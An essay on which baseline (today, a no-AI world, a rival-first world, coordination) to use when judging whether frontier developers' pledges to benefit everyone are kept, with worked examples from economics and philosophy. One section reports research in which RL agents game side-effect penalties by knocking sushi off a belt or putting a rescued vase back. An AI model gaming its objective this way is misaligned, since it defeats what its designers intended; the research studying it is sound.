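# Counterfactual baselines for judging whether advanced AI benefits everyone

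## What a claim of benefit compares

In AI ethics and governance, a baseline is the state of affairs with which someone compares an outcome when calling it a benefit or a harm. Some baselines are counterfactual: they describe what would have happened without some act or event. A doctor who says that a vaccine benefited a child has in mind the illness the child would otherwise have risked. A worker who says that a pay rise benefited her is more likely thinking of last year's wages. In everyday cases the two comparisons usually lead to the same conclusion, so nobody needs to ask which one a speaker is using. They can lead to very different conclusions about a technology that takes years to have its effects, while the rest of the economy keeps changing and several companies and states try to build the same thing.

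OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI systems of their time. Both have promised to benefit humanity and have built that promise into their legal form as public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with a public good. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes this as a requirement to advance the company's stated mission, which a conventional corporation does not have. Anyone who wants to check whether a company is meeting such a requirement needs a baseline.

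### The wording of the pledges

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also commits to using any influence it has over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all", and to avoiding uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". OpenAI does not specify in the Charter what people's situation has to be better than. Suppose AGI arrives and a farmer's income rises, but by less than it would have risen without AGI. A reader of the Charter cannot tell whether the farmer has benefited in OpenAI's sense.

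As a non-profit, OpenAI had to describe its mission in each year's US tax return, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) collected the entries for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In 2016 the goal was to develop digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". That wording compares different ways of advancing the technology, but leaves open whether advancing it at all would make people better off. OpenAI dropped "as a whole" in 2020 and "most likely to" in 2021, and by 2024 it had cut the entry to a single sentence, in which AGI "benefits all of humanity". The total benefit to humanity can rise while many people lose, so "all of humanity", if it means each person, is a much harder promise to keep than "humanity as a whole". OpenAI may not have intended the difference, since its Charter already used "all of humanity" in 2018,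 when the tax return still had the older phrase.

Two statements from 2026 come closer to naming a comparison. In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026) predicts that "most people could live more meaningful lives than most are able to today", and he closes with a commitment to help "make the future better than the past". Both phrases compare the future with what people have or have had. But the first is about most people and the second about the future in general, and he ties neither to the mission sentence, which he repeats without qualification. He also expects AI to be "hugely beneficial on the whole", which is a claim about a total, and wants everyone to be able to have "an excellent life", which sets a level for people to reach without comparing it with any other outcome.

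Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, restate the mission six weeks later, on 8 June, and illustrate it with a before-and-after account of US rural electrification. On distribution, they mostly promise access. They want everyone on Earth to have a "personal AGI" and "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity that AI creates. A person can have both and still end up poorer than she was before, or poorer than she would otherwise have been.

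OpenAI has also compared building the technology with not building it. In an essay on how it plans for AGI, OpenAI argued that, because the upside is so great, stopping development forever is neither possible nor desirable, and that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one. But in *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, the company said it would "rather never build superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its own future. This statement comes closest of all these to giving a condition under which OpenAI's work would fail to be a benefit. The condition covers only loss of control, so it would not rule out a world in which people stay in control but a third of them are poorer because of AI.

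Anthropic words its promise differently but also leaves the comparison unspecified. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company must balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. "Long-term" roughly indicates when to assess the benefit, but not what to compare. Anthropic's earliest corporate document, a 2021 text that Willison (2026) also found, has "improvement of humanity" where later versions have "benefit", and "improvement" at least suggests a comparison between before and after.

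Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, does give a definite alternative. It calls Anthropic's position "a calculated bet". "If powerful AI is coming regardless", it argues, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers less focused on safety. The comparison is therefore with a world in which somebody else leads. However, Anthropic uses it to justify building AI at all, not to explain what "benefit" means in the corporate purpose.

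The lack of a stated baseline makes it harder to hold Anthropic to its word. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reported that the company told investors it could not assure them that it would achieve its purpose or that the "expected positive impact" would follow. That is an ordinary caution about an uncertain future, but defining success is a harder problem. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, experts say that the company's governance leaves it wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Much of that leeway plausibly comes from the missing baseline.

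### Benefit as a difference between two outcomes

Write $w_i(x)$ for how well person $i$ fares in outcome $x$, on some scale of well-being, and write $z$ for the baseline. The benefit of $x$ to person $i$ is then

$$b_i(x, z) = w_i(x) - w_i(z).$$

Person $i$ benefits if $b_i(x, z)$ is positive, is harmed if it is negative, and fares equally well either way if it is zero. Outcome $x$ benefits everyone, against baseline $z$, only if $b_i(x, z) > 0$ for each person $i$. A single negative value makes the claim false, however much the others gain. People can easily substitute weaker claims for this one. "Beneficial on the whole" requires only that the sum of all the $b_i$ be positive, and "most people benefit" requires only that more than half of them be positive.

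Replacing one baseline $z$ with another, $z'$, adds the same amount, $w_i(z) - w_i(z')$, to person $i$'s benefit from every possible outcome. The change therefore moves the line between benefit and harm but never affects which of two outcomes is better for that person. A company that only wanted to bring about the best outcome within its reach would not need a baseline. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* includes an aim of this kind, to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". To apply it, the company needs a list of the outcomes open to it and some way of adding up how well people fare, while a company that promises a benefit also needs a baseline.

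The formula works only if one scale can measure how well a life goes, which philosophers dispute. It also requires person $i$ to exist in both $x$ and $z$. This will not hold for many people born after AI has changed who meets whom and when, and "better off than otherwise" may have no clear meaning for them. Nobody knows $w_i(x)$ in advance, so a developer that promises a benefit could mean either that each person's expected well-being will be higher or that each person will in fact do better. A gamble can raise everyone's expected well-being and still leave many people worse off.

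### The candidates for the baseline

The *status quo baseline* is people's situation today, before advanced AI has had its main effects. It's the only baseline that anyone can observe directly. The *no-AI baseline* is how people would fare over the same years if nobody built advanced AI, including whatever ordinary growth, medicine and schooling would have brought them. Altman's "than most are able to today" is a status quo comparison. OpenAI's remark about never building superintelligence is close to a no-AI comparison, though it excludes only the most powerful systems.

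Two further baselines concern who builds advanced AI. The *rival-first baseline* is how people would fare if a competing company or state built it first. The *developer-absent baseline* is how people would fare if one particular developer did not exist or took no part, and everyone else reacted accordingly. These may or may not describe the same world, because if a company withdrew, its rival might carry on as before, slow down because it no longer had a competitor to beat, or hire the company's staff and speed up. Anthropic's argument in the constitution has elements of both baselines. Anthropic considers what would happen if it ceded its place, and describes a world with less careful developers in the lead.

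The *coordinated baseline* is how people would fare if developers and governments agreed on a slower or safer course. The *moralised baseline* is how people would fare if they received what others owe them, whether or not they actually would have. If a landlord returns a deposit he was planning to keep, the tenant is better off than she would have been, but no better off than under the moralised baseline, because he owed her the money.

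### Three groups and five worlds

An example with invented numbers lets readers check these comparisons. It involves a society of three equal-sized groups, each represented by a typical member. The shareholder owns part of the AI industry, the clerk does office work that AI can also do, and the farmer lives in a poor region where incomes were already rising. An income-like index measures how each fares, and points can be transferred between groups without loss. All figures except today's are for the same later year.

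| World | Shareholder | Clerk | Farmer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 50 | 50 | 20 | 120 |
| No advanced AI | 60 | 60 | 35 | 155 |
| A rival builds it first | 40 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| The developer builds it | 90 | 45 | 30 | 165 |
| Coordinated, slower course | 80 | 65 | 45 | 190 |

If the developer builds advanced AI, the fourth row is the actual outcome. Subtracting any other row from it gives each group's benefit with that other row as the baseline.

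| The developer's world compared with | Shareholder | Clerk | Farmer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | +40 | −5 | +10 | +45 |
| No advanced AI | +30 | −15 | −5 | +10 |
| A rival builds it first | +50 | +25 | +20 | +95 |
| Coordinated, slower course | +10 | −20 | −15 | −25 |

Of the four baselines, only the rival-first world is worse for all three groups than the developer's world. Compared with today, two of the three groups gain and the total rises, so Altman's "most people" and "on the whole" would both be true, but "all of humanity" would be false. Compared with a world without advanced AI, only the shareholder gains. The total is still 10 points higher, because the shareholder gains 30 points while the clerk and the farmer lose 20 between them, so transfers could in principle leave everyone better off. Compared with the coordinated course, even the total is lower.

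In the later year, the farmer is 10 points above where she stands today, so interviews before and after would record an improvement. But she is 5 points below where she would have been without advanced AI, because ordinary growth alone would have given her 15 points. The clerk would have gained 10 points from ordinary growth, but AI lowered his total by 15, so his loss shows up even in a comparison with today.

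Without advanced AI, everyone does better than today, by 10, 10 and 15 points. If the rival builds it first, everyone does worse than today, by 10, 30 and 10 points, and worse than without advanced AI, by 20, 40 and 25. The coordinated course beats today by 30, 15 and 25 points, the no-AI world by 20, 5 and 10, and the rival-first world by 40, 45 and 35. A pledge to benefit everyone can therefore be kept in this society through coordination, whichever of those three worlds is the baseline. The choice of baseline matters for the developer's world, which benefits everyone only when compared with the rival-first world. The shareholder does 10 points better in the developer's world than under coordination, which gives the people who own the industry a reason to prefer the developer's world.

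The table has no row for the developer-absent baseline or the moralised baseline. The numbers for the developer-absent baseline depend on what other developers would do, and could match the rival-first row, match the no-AI row, or fall between the two. The moralised baseline requires a view about what the clerk and the farmer have a claim to, which a forecast cannot supply.

### Three questions that share the word "benefit"

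People who agree on the numbers can still misunderstand each other, because "AI benefited the farmer" can answer several questions. One is whether the outcome is good for people. Answering it only requires comparing the outcome with a baseline, regardless of who caused the outcome.

Another speaker may want to know whether this developer caused the good. Suppose that a second company, just as careful, would have released an equivalent system a month later, and that the farmer would have ended up at 30 either way. She is still 10 points above today's level, but the developer has contributed almost nothing to that gain. Only the developer-absent baseline shows this. OpenAI's wording falls somewhere between the two questions. In the Charter, OpenAI says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome", and promises, under certain conditions, to stop competing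 with a safer project and assist it. OpenAI can therefore succeed without building AGI itself, but its work must have helped.

Whether the developer was right to act is a separate question, which depends on what it knew, what risks it imposed on people who had no say, and what else it could have done. A developer that releases a system it believes has an even chance of causing a disaster acts recklessly, even if it is lucky and the outcome is good. A careful developer can also cause harm through bad luck. Anthropic's "calculated bet" is a defence of a choice made under uncertainty, so it could be sound even if the clerk ended up worse off than he is today.

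In the example, how much the developer is to blame depends largely on what else it could have done. If it could have helped bring about the coordinated course but went ahead alone, the clerk lost 20 points and the farmer 15 so that the shareholder could gain 10. If no other developer or government would have agreed to slow down, the coordinated course was not possible, and it is much harder to blame the developer for failing to deliver it.

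## The world today as the baseline

People can observe today's situation directly, so they can check a promise against it themselves. A clerk can compare two payslips to see whether he is worse off than before advanced AI. But he would need a forecast to tell how he would have fared without it, and the people best equipped to make one may work for the company whose promise he is checking.

People also plan their lives around their present situation. They take on mortgages that their current salaries can cover and train for jobs that already exist. If the clerk's income falls below today's level, he may have to sell his house. He can probably still meet his commitments if his income stays the same, though he misses out on a gain he hoped for.

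The ordinary meaning of "benefit" also supports using the world today as the baseline. Suppose a company takes over a factory and promises the workers that they will be better off. A year later it cuts their pay by 5% and explains that the factory would otherwise have closed. Even if that is true and the takeover was good for them, most of the workers would say that the company broke its promise, because they took "better off" to mean compared with the pay they already had. Many people who read that AGI will benefit all of humanity presumably understand it in the same way, so a developer that means something weaker should say so.

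### Before and after, with and without

Economists who appraise projects, such as dams or research programmes, generally reject the present as a baseline, and so do official appraisal rules. The economist David Pannell uses wheat to explain why in Pannell Discussions' *Thinking like an economist 24* (2007). A region's farms yield 1.5 tonnes per hectare, and the best forecast is that they will yield 2.0 tonnes by 2020 if a research project goes ahead. Other groups are improving wheat too, so the yield might reach 1.8 tonnes without the project. The project would then add only 0.2 tonnes in 2020, rather than the 0.5 tonnes suggested by a comparison with today's yield. Taking the difference in each year and discounting later years at 5%, Pannell puts the average gain at 0.06 tonnes.

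The first figure comes from a before-and-after comparison and the last from a with-and-without comparison. A before-and-after comparison assumes that the project more or less caused whatever changed. *Impact Evaluation*, by the Japanese development foundation FASID, calls this assumption "almost never valid". Markets, politics and populations also change while projects run.

The two comparisons differ by a fixed amount. Write $T$ for today, $N$ for the later year without advanced AI and $x$ for the same year with it. Then for person $i$

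$$w_i(x) - w_i(T) = [w_i(x) - w_i(N)] + [w_i(N) - w_i(T)].$$

The left-hand side is the before-and-after change. The first bracket is the difference AI makes, and the second is the change that was coming anyway. For the farmer in the earlier example, 10 = −5 + 15. Incomes and medicine would probably keep improving without advanced AI, so the second bracket is positive for most people. A developer whose systems helped nobody could therefore still report truthfully, twenty years later, that nearly everyone was better off than before.

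When things are getting worse, comparing with today understates the benefit instead. Pannell mentions that disease or pesticide resistance can drive yields down. Suppose they would have cut a farmer's yield from 1.5 tonnes to 1.1, but research holds it at 1.4. The research has gained him 0.3 tonnes, although his yield is 0.1 tonnes lower than before. Similarly, new antibiotics designed with AI might slow a rise in deaths from resistant infections without stopping it. Patients would then fare worse than patients do now, so a developer that had pledged to improve on today would have failed, despite saving many lives.

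The effects of advanced AI can be compared with the world today or with the world as it would have become without advanced AI. The two comparisons would always give the same answer only if nothing else were changing. In *Ranking environmental projects 3*, Pannell makes this point about environmental assets, whose condition would probably change even if nobody intervened.

Comparing outcomes with and without a project is better than comparing them before and after, but Pannell admits that it is harder. Evaluators have to predict everything that would happen without the project, including whether other researchers would succeed. They can sometimes avoid part of this guesswork by observing people the project did not reach. The World Bank's evaluation group describes econometricians who insist on well-designed samples of project and comparison groups, and others who doubt that a single number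 can capture a complex social intervention. A technology that reaches most of the world within a few years leaves hardly anyone to serve as a comparison group.

### What the electricity figures can show

Altman and Pachocki's before-and-after account of electricity begins in the 1920s, when people in rural American towns hauled water and washed clothes by hand. By the end of the century, they write, the average lifespan had risen by about 23 years and average income, after inflation, by "about 50% or so". They say the same thing is happening again with AI. They give no source or starting year for either figure and don't estimate how Americans would have fared without electricity.

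They credit this to advances in healthcare, sanitation and living standards, and say that electrification and related technology "enabled or accelerated" many of them. Enabling and accelerating imply different counterfactuals, even though the 23 years would be the same in both cases. If a treatment could not exist without electricity, then a world without electricity loses every year of life that the treatment added. If electricity only brought the treatment forward by a decade, most of its effect on lifespan might have arrived by the end of the century anyway.

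The figure shows that lives grew longer while electricity spread, so any harm from electrification was too small to cancel the other improvements. It doesn't set even an upper limit on electricity's contribution, which could have been more than 23 years if smoking and road accidents were shortening lives over the same period. The contributions of different causes also don't have to add up to the total. A vaccine that must stay cold protects a child only if her clinic has both the vaccine and a refrigerator. She loses the whole benefit if either is missing, so a with-and-without comparison attributes the whole benefit to each.

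To isolate electricity's share, a historian could compare similar counties that got power lines in different years. The comparison would capture the effects of lighting, pumps and refrigerators in the home. It would largely miss medicines and machines that factories elsewhere made with electricity, because people in counties without power could buy those too. But Altman and Pachocki think the deeper impact of electricity came from later possibilities like these, which are the hardest to measure this way.

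Both figures are also averages. Altman and Pachocki acknowledge that many of the benefits reached people unevenly. A promise to benefit all of humanity includes the men who used to deliver ice, but average income can rise by half even if those men never earn as much again.

### Starting states and inaction in AI safety

Researchers in technical AI safety met the same distinction when they tried to stop AI agents from doing unnecessary damage. In reinforcement learning, a designer trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward for completing a task. If the reward covers only crossing a room quickly, the agent may walk straight through a vase, because the designer forgot to mention vases. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the world, and the designer then has to choose the state from which to measure change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects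 using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how much the actual state $s_{t+1}$ differs from the baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ scales the penalty for that difference.

The simplest choice is a starting-state baseline, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tried it in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so it counts as damage against the starting state, and the agent gets a smaller penalty if it removes the dish first. Under two of the three measures of change they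 tested, agents did this and scored 0, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8. The third measure made no difference, because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did.

An inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing. In the sushi test, the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gains nothing by interfering, and agents performed almost perfectly under every measure. A different fault appeared in a second test, where a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase departs from the baseline, and the agent keeps losing points for it. Under several versions of the penalty, agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which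 Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

The vase problem doesn't carry over to judging whether AI benefits people. It arises because the penalty measures distance from the baseline, so a rescue can be penalized as much as an accident. The benefit $b_i$ can be positive or negative, so against the inaction baseline the rescued vase counts as a gain for its owner, and breaking it doesn't improve the result. The sushi problem carries over better. In that problem, the designer penalized the agent for a change that was already under way. Someone who credits AI with ordinary economic growth, or blames it for a decline that began earlier, makes the same mistake.

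Krakovna and colleagues proposed comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, while also projecting that action's delayed effects. This stepwise baseline avoided both faults in their tests. Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can leave an agent with no reason to prevent delayed harm from its own earlier actions. In the paper's example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The 2020 paper recommends comparing with inaction from the beginning instead.

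Anyone who uses today's world as a baseline over several years has to fix it to a date. Otherwise, a developer could compare each new model with the world as it was after the previous model's release. Clerks who lost their jobs to the previous model would then be part of the baseline, and leaving them unemployed would count as no harm.

Inaction can also be a poor standard. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had noted in a 2018 paper that if a crash is the default, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. In 2020 they stated that the baseline represents what happens by default, which need not be safe or good, and they left open how to choose it. Lindner and colleagues concluded that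 the field still needed a baseline under which an agent would close the door but would not put the vase back on the belt.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends one of these penalties by adjusting its strength as the agent operates. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use an inaction baseline to separate beneficial from detrimental AI. Let $h_0$ be the path the world takes from its present state if nobody deploys the agent, and $R(h_0)$ the score that the designer's true preferences give that path, usually with less weight on later years. They call the expected score $\mathbb{E}[R(h_0)]$ the baseline value, and an agent that does worse than this is detrimental. The comparison is between two paths that both start from today's world. An agent that only knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline value, so Marklund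 and colleagues add a second, usually much lower reference point, the value of a path that has nothing to do with what people want. How far an agent falls towards this point indicates how much it has undone of what people have built up.

One reason to care about the present, apart from habit, is that people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) used this idea to teach robots what to leave alone. If someone has been living in a room and all the vases in it are unbroken, she probably cares about vases. But some of the things people have arranged are meant to move. In one of the paper's tests, an agent that loses points for any departure from the initial state immediately breaks a moving toy train, because a broken train stays where it is.

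### Whether today deserves moral weight

In that experiment, Alice arranged the room alone, but the present state of a society reflects the wishes of many people, some of whom had far more power than others to get what they wanted.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to American constitutional law. His 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy" criticised *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down, in the name of liberty of contract, a limit of 10 hours a day and 60 hours a week for bakery workers (Reason, *Lochner and Liberty*). *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* summarises his view that the judges mistook the common law for part of nature, tried to preserve the existing distribution of wealth, and treated government inaction as the baseline. Sunstein later extended the criticism in *The Partial Constitution*. A review of the book reports his complaint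 that the Court judges both government action and inaction against the status quo.

Who owns what today depends on laws of property, contract and inheritance, which governments wrote and courts enforce. On this view, a government that leaves the distribution alone is still upholding one arrangement over others, so it isn't neutral and must give reasons, as reformers must. Big Think summarizes Sunstein as denying that market outcomes are neutral, since they reflect how power is distributed in society. This argument doesn't depend on what the judges of 1905 believed, which historians can dispute.

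In the example of the three groups, the shareholder starts at 50 and the farmer at 20. A developer that raised each of them by one point would make both better off than they are today, but this baseline doesn't measure the 30-point gap between them. The farmer's gain is still real, but Sunstein's criticism undermines the further claim that she has nothing to complain about because she gained. Comparing worlds with and without advanced AI doesn't remove the problem, because a world without it would inherit much of today's distribution.

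### Status quo bias and the reversal test

People may also overrate the present just because it is familiar. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006) as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Their evidence includes a survey of Californian electricity customers, who chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% chose the service that the first group had.

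Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group heard the same options described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, and 78% chose the gamble. The first group's options were described against a baseline where everyone dies, and the second group's against one where nobody does. Changing the baseline changed what most people chose, even though it can't change which outcome is better for anyone.

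Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to check a judgment for status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too. She should then be able to explain why changing the present level in either direction can't improve it. Most possible levels of a quantity are not better than all nearby levels, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. If she has no explanation, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias. Their example is human intelligence, which many people would not want to see either raised or lowered.

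With AI, the quantity might be the share of office work that machines do. Someone who would regret both a small rise and a small fall should be able to say what is special about this year's share. The test has much less force against someone who objects to machines taking over all office work within ten years. Bostrom and Ord note that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they missed a way of meeting its burden of proof.

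Some defences of the status quo do not depend on bias. The United States may be right to keep its old units of measurement, even if the metric system is better, because switching would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord reply, in the case of raising intelligence, that the disruption happens once while the benefits are permanent. This is a good reply if we are judging the total benefit to society over time, but it is weaker if everyone has to benefit. For example, a clerk who loses his job at 58 may retire before the benefit reaches him.

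Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to address the worry about transition costs. In it, a poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence, and people take a gene therapy that permanently offsets the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were at the start. Almost nobody would want to add more poison to prevent this, and they infer that enhancement would have been good in the first place. The story is persuasive partly because the people who gain are the same people who would otherwise go on suffering the damage. If a shareholder gained and a clerk lost, objecting to the change would look much less like a bias.

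Risk can also justify caution, though Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. They concede that attachment to what one has is not necessarily irrational. When experimenters handed out mugs and chocolate bars at random, about 90% of people kept whichever they had received, perhaps because they had grown fond of it. The consequences of a change include its effects on such feelings and the disruption of people's plans. A defender of existing entitlements can add that a woman who has saved for thirty years has a claim to her savings that she wouldn't have to a windfall of the same size.

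These replies justify protecting only some of what people have today. A factory owner who profits by polluting a river is as used to his profits as the saver is to her savings, and he may have borrowed against them, but he has no comparable claim to keep them. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how each person came by the money, which a record of today's incomes doesn't show. The argument from expectations can also support a baseline above today's level. A clerk on a pay scale with yearly rises may have taken out a mortgage that he can afford only if the rises come. If his salary stops rising because of AI, he is as well off as before by the status quo baseline, but he can't make the payments.

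## A world without advanced AI as the baseline

The no-AI baseline allows for ordinary growth, but anyone using it has to describe it first, and two people may imagine very different worlds "without AI."

### What "without AI" removes

Philosophers often analyse counterfactuals with an account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. To judge whether a match would have gone ahead if it had rained, we consider the possible world most like ours in which it rained, and see whether the match goes ahead there. Uzquiano's *Conditionals* describes this world as a minimal departure from ours, one that differs only as much as the condition requires.

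Which technologies the baseline world lacks depends on how we define "without advanced AI." If nobody had ever used machine learning, the world would lack spam filters, automatic translation and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. If nobody builds anything more capable than today's systems, all of these remain. If the definition only rules out building a general system before 2060, people may still have one after that.

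Whether the baseline excludes only advanced AI or all machine learning can change whether someone is judged to have benefited. In the example of the three groups, the farmer ends up at 30 with advanced AI and 35 without it, a loss of 5. Suppose 7 of those 35 points come from weather forecasts and crop-disease apps that run on machine learning. Someone who excluded all machine learning would put her baseline at 28 and report a gain of 2.

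The pledges concern AGI and other advanced systems, so a fair test keeps whatever AI people already had when the company made its pledge and removes only more capable systems. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, years before ChatGPT, so with a baseline of 2018 AI, ChatGPT counts towards the company's record, along with any harm it does. It would not count with a baseline of 2026 AI, which already includes it.

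Pausing AI development removes the danger that comes with each further step in capability, but people remain exposed to the danger of the systems they already have. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical treatment of when a lab should delay, separates these two dangers.

The idea of the nearest world also causes trouble. Suppose developers build AGI in 2035, and we ask how people would have fared without it. The world most like ours might be one in which a crucial experiment failed and developers built AGI in 2036. Compared with that world, AGI brings only a year's head start. Philosophers illustrate the problem with President Nixon and the nuclear button. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where the button failed to work would be far more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. Lewis replied that rough resemblance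 in later events should count for little or nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attempts to settle particular counterfactuals by similarity have attracted intense criticism.

When the baseline is a world without advanced AI, it is safer to state what prevents the AI and for how long. A worldwide ban would need inspectors and perhaps a lot of surveillance. A war that destroyed the chip factories would make people poorer in many other ways. If AGI were technically impossible, engineers and investors would move on to other projects, some of them useful. The same clerk might earn a different salary in each of these worlds.

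### Benefit as earlier arrival

Even without advanced AI, people would probably eventually get much of what AI developers promise. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that "powerful AI" would compress the progress human biologists "would have achieved over the next 50-100 years into 5-10 years". By "powerful AI" he means, roughly, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He estimates what that progress would include by asking what humans could do in a century without AI. His prediction therefore assumes a baseline in which most of the same cures arrive later without AI.

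Amodei's main reason is that a few discoveries drive most of biology, and that people could often have made them sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

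Cancer is one of his examples. Death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, so he considers human scientists on track to eliminate most cancer this century. He thinks AI could help cut deaths by 95% or more. At a steady 2% a year, deaths would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. Unless human progress sped up, part of the reduction he expects would therefore go beyond what scientists would achieve in the next century without AI.

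In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. A slightly earlier cure could have given his father years of life, but it would have been no extra benefit to patients who fell ill after the actual cure arrived. He also argues there for slowing AI down, because an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. That delay would also postpone cures.

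An example shows roughly what an earlier cure is worth. Suppose AI helps to find a cure in 2035 that human researchers would otherwise have found in 2060. The disease kills a million people a year, each of whom would have lived another 12 years, and the cure reaches everyone at once. The gain is then

$$25 \text{ years} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ deaths a year} \times 12 \text{ years} = 300 \text{ million years of life}.$$

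If ordinary treatment would have reduced deaths by 2% a year after 2035, the earlier cure prevents about 20 million deaths instead of 25 million, and the gain falls to about 240 million years of life. If humans would never have found the cure, the gain is 780 million years by 2100 and grows every year after that. A slow rollout doesn't change the gain if the 2060 cure would have spread equally slowly. But if AI's cure takes ten years longer to reach the farmer's region than the later cure would have, people there gain 15 years of protection instead of 25.

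Shared among 8 billion people, 300 million years comes to about two weeks each, but all of those years go to about one person in 320, who receives an average of 12 years. A man who would have caught the disease in 2061 gains nothing from the earlier date. Everyone at risk before 2060 benefits in expectation, but only those who would have died actually benefit, along with their families and friends.

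AI can also cause losses sooner than they would otherwise have happened. If AI takes a clerk's job in 2035, it makes little difference to him that someone would have automated the job by 2060 anyway, because he would have retired by then.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Faster progress may carry a risk of killing everyone, and the economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of that risk is worth accepting. In his simplest model, using AI for $T$ years multiplies consumption per person by $e^{gT}$, where $g$ is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$, where $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction. A planner who wants the highest expected well-being should keep using AI until consumption reaches the level $c^*$ at which

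$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}, \qquad \text{where } v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}.$$

Here $u(c)$ is the well-being a person gets from consuming $c$ in a year, and $u'(c)$ is what a little more consumption would add. The ratio $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so at some point further growth stops being worth the risk.

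Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, figures Jones says he made up for illustration. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner runs AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If extra consumption loses value faster (a parameter $\gamma$ is 2 instead of 1), the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never starts.

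In this simple model, consumption stays at its present level for ever if nobody uses AI. The alternative to AI is therefore today's world, even though the model looks like a comparison with and without AI. Jones corrects this in a second version. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, with neither rate ever changing. AI raises growth from $g_0$ to $g_{ai}$ and may lower mortality from $m_0$ to $m_{ai}$, but carries a one-time risk of extinction. The planner should accept any risk below

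$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U(g_0, m_0)}{U(g_{ai}, m_{ai})},$$

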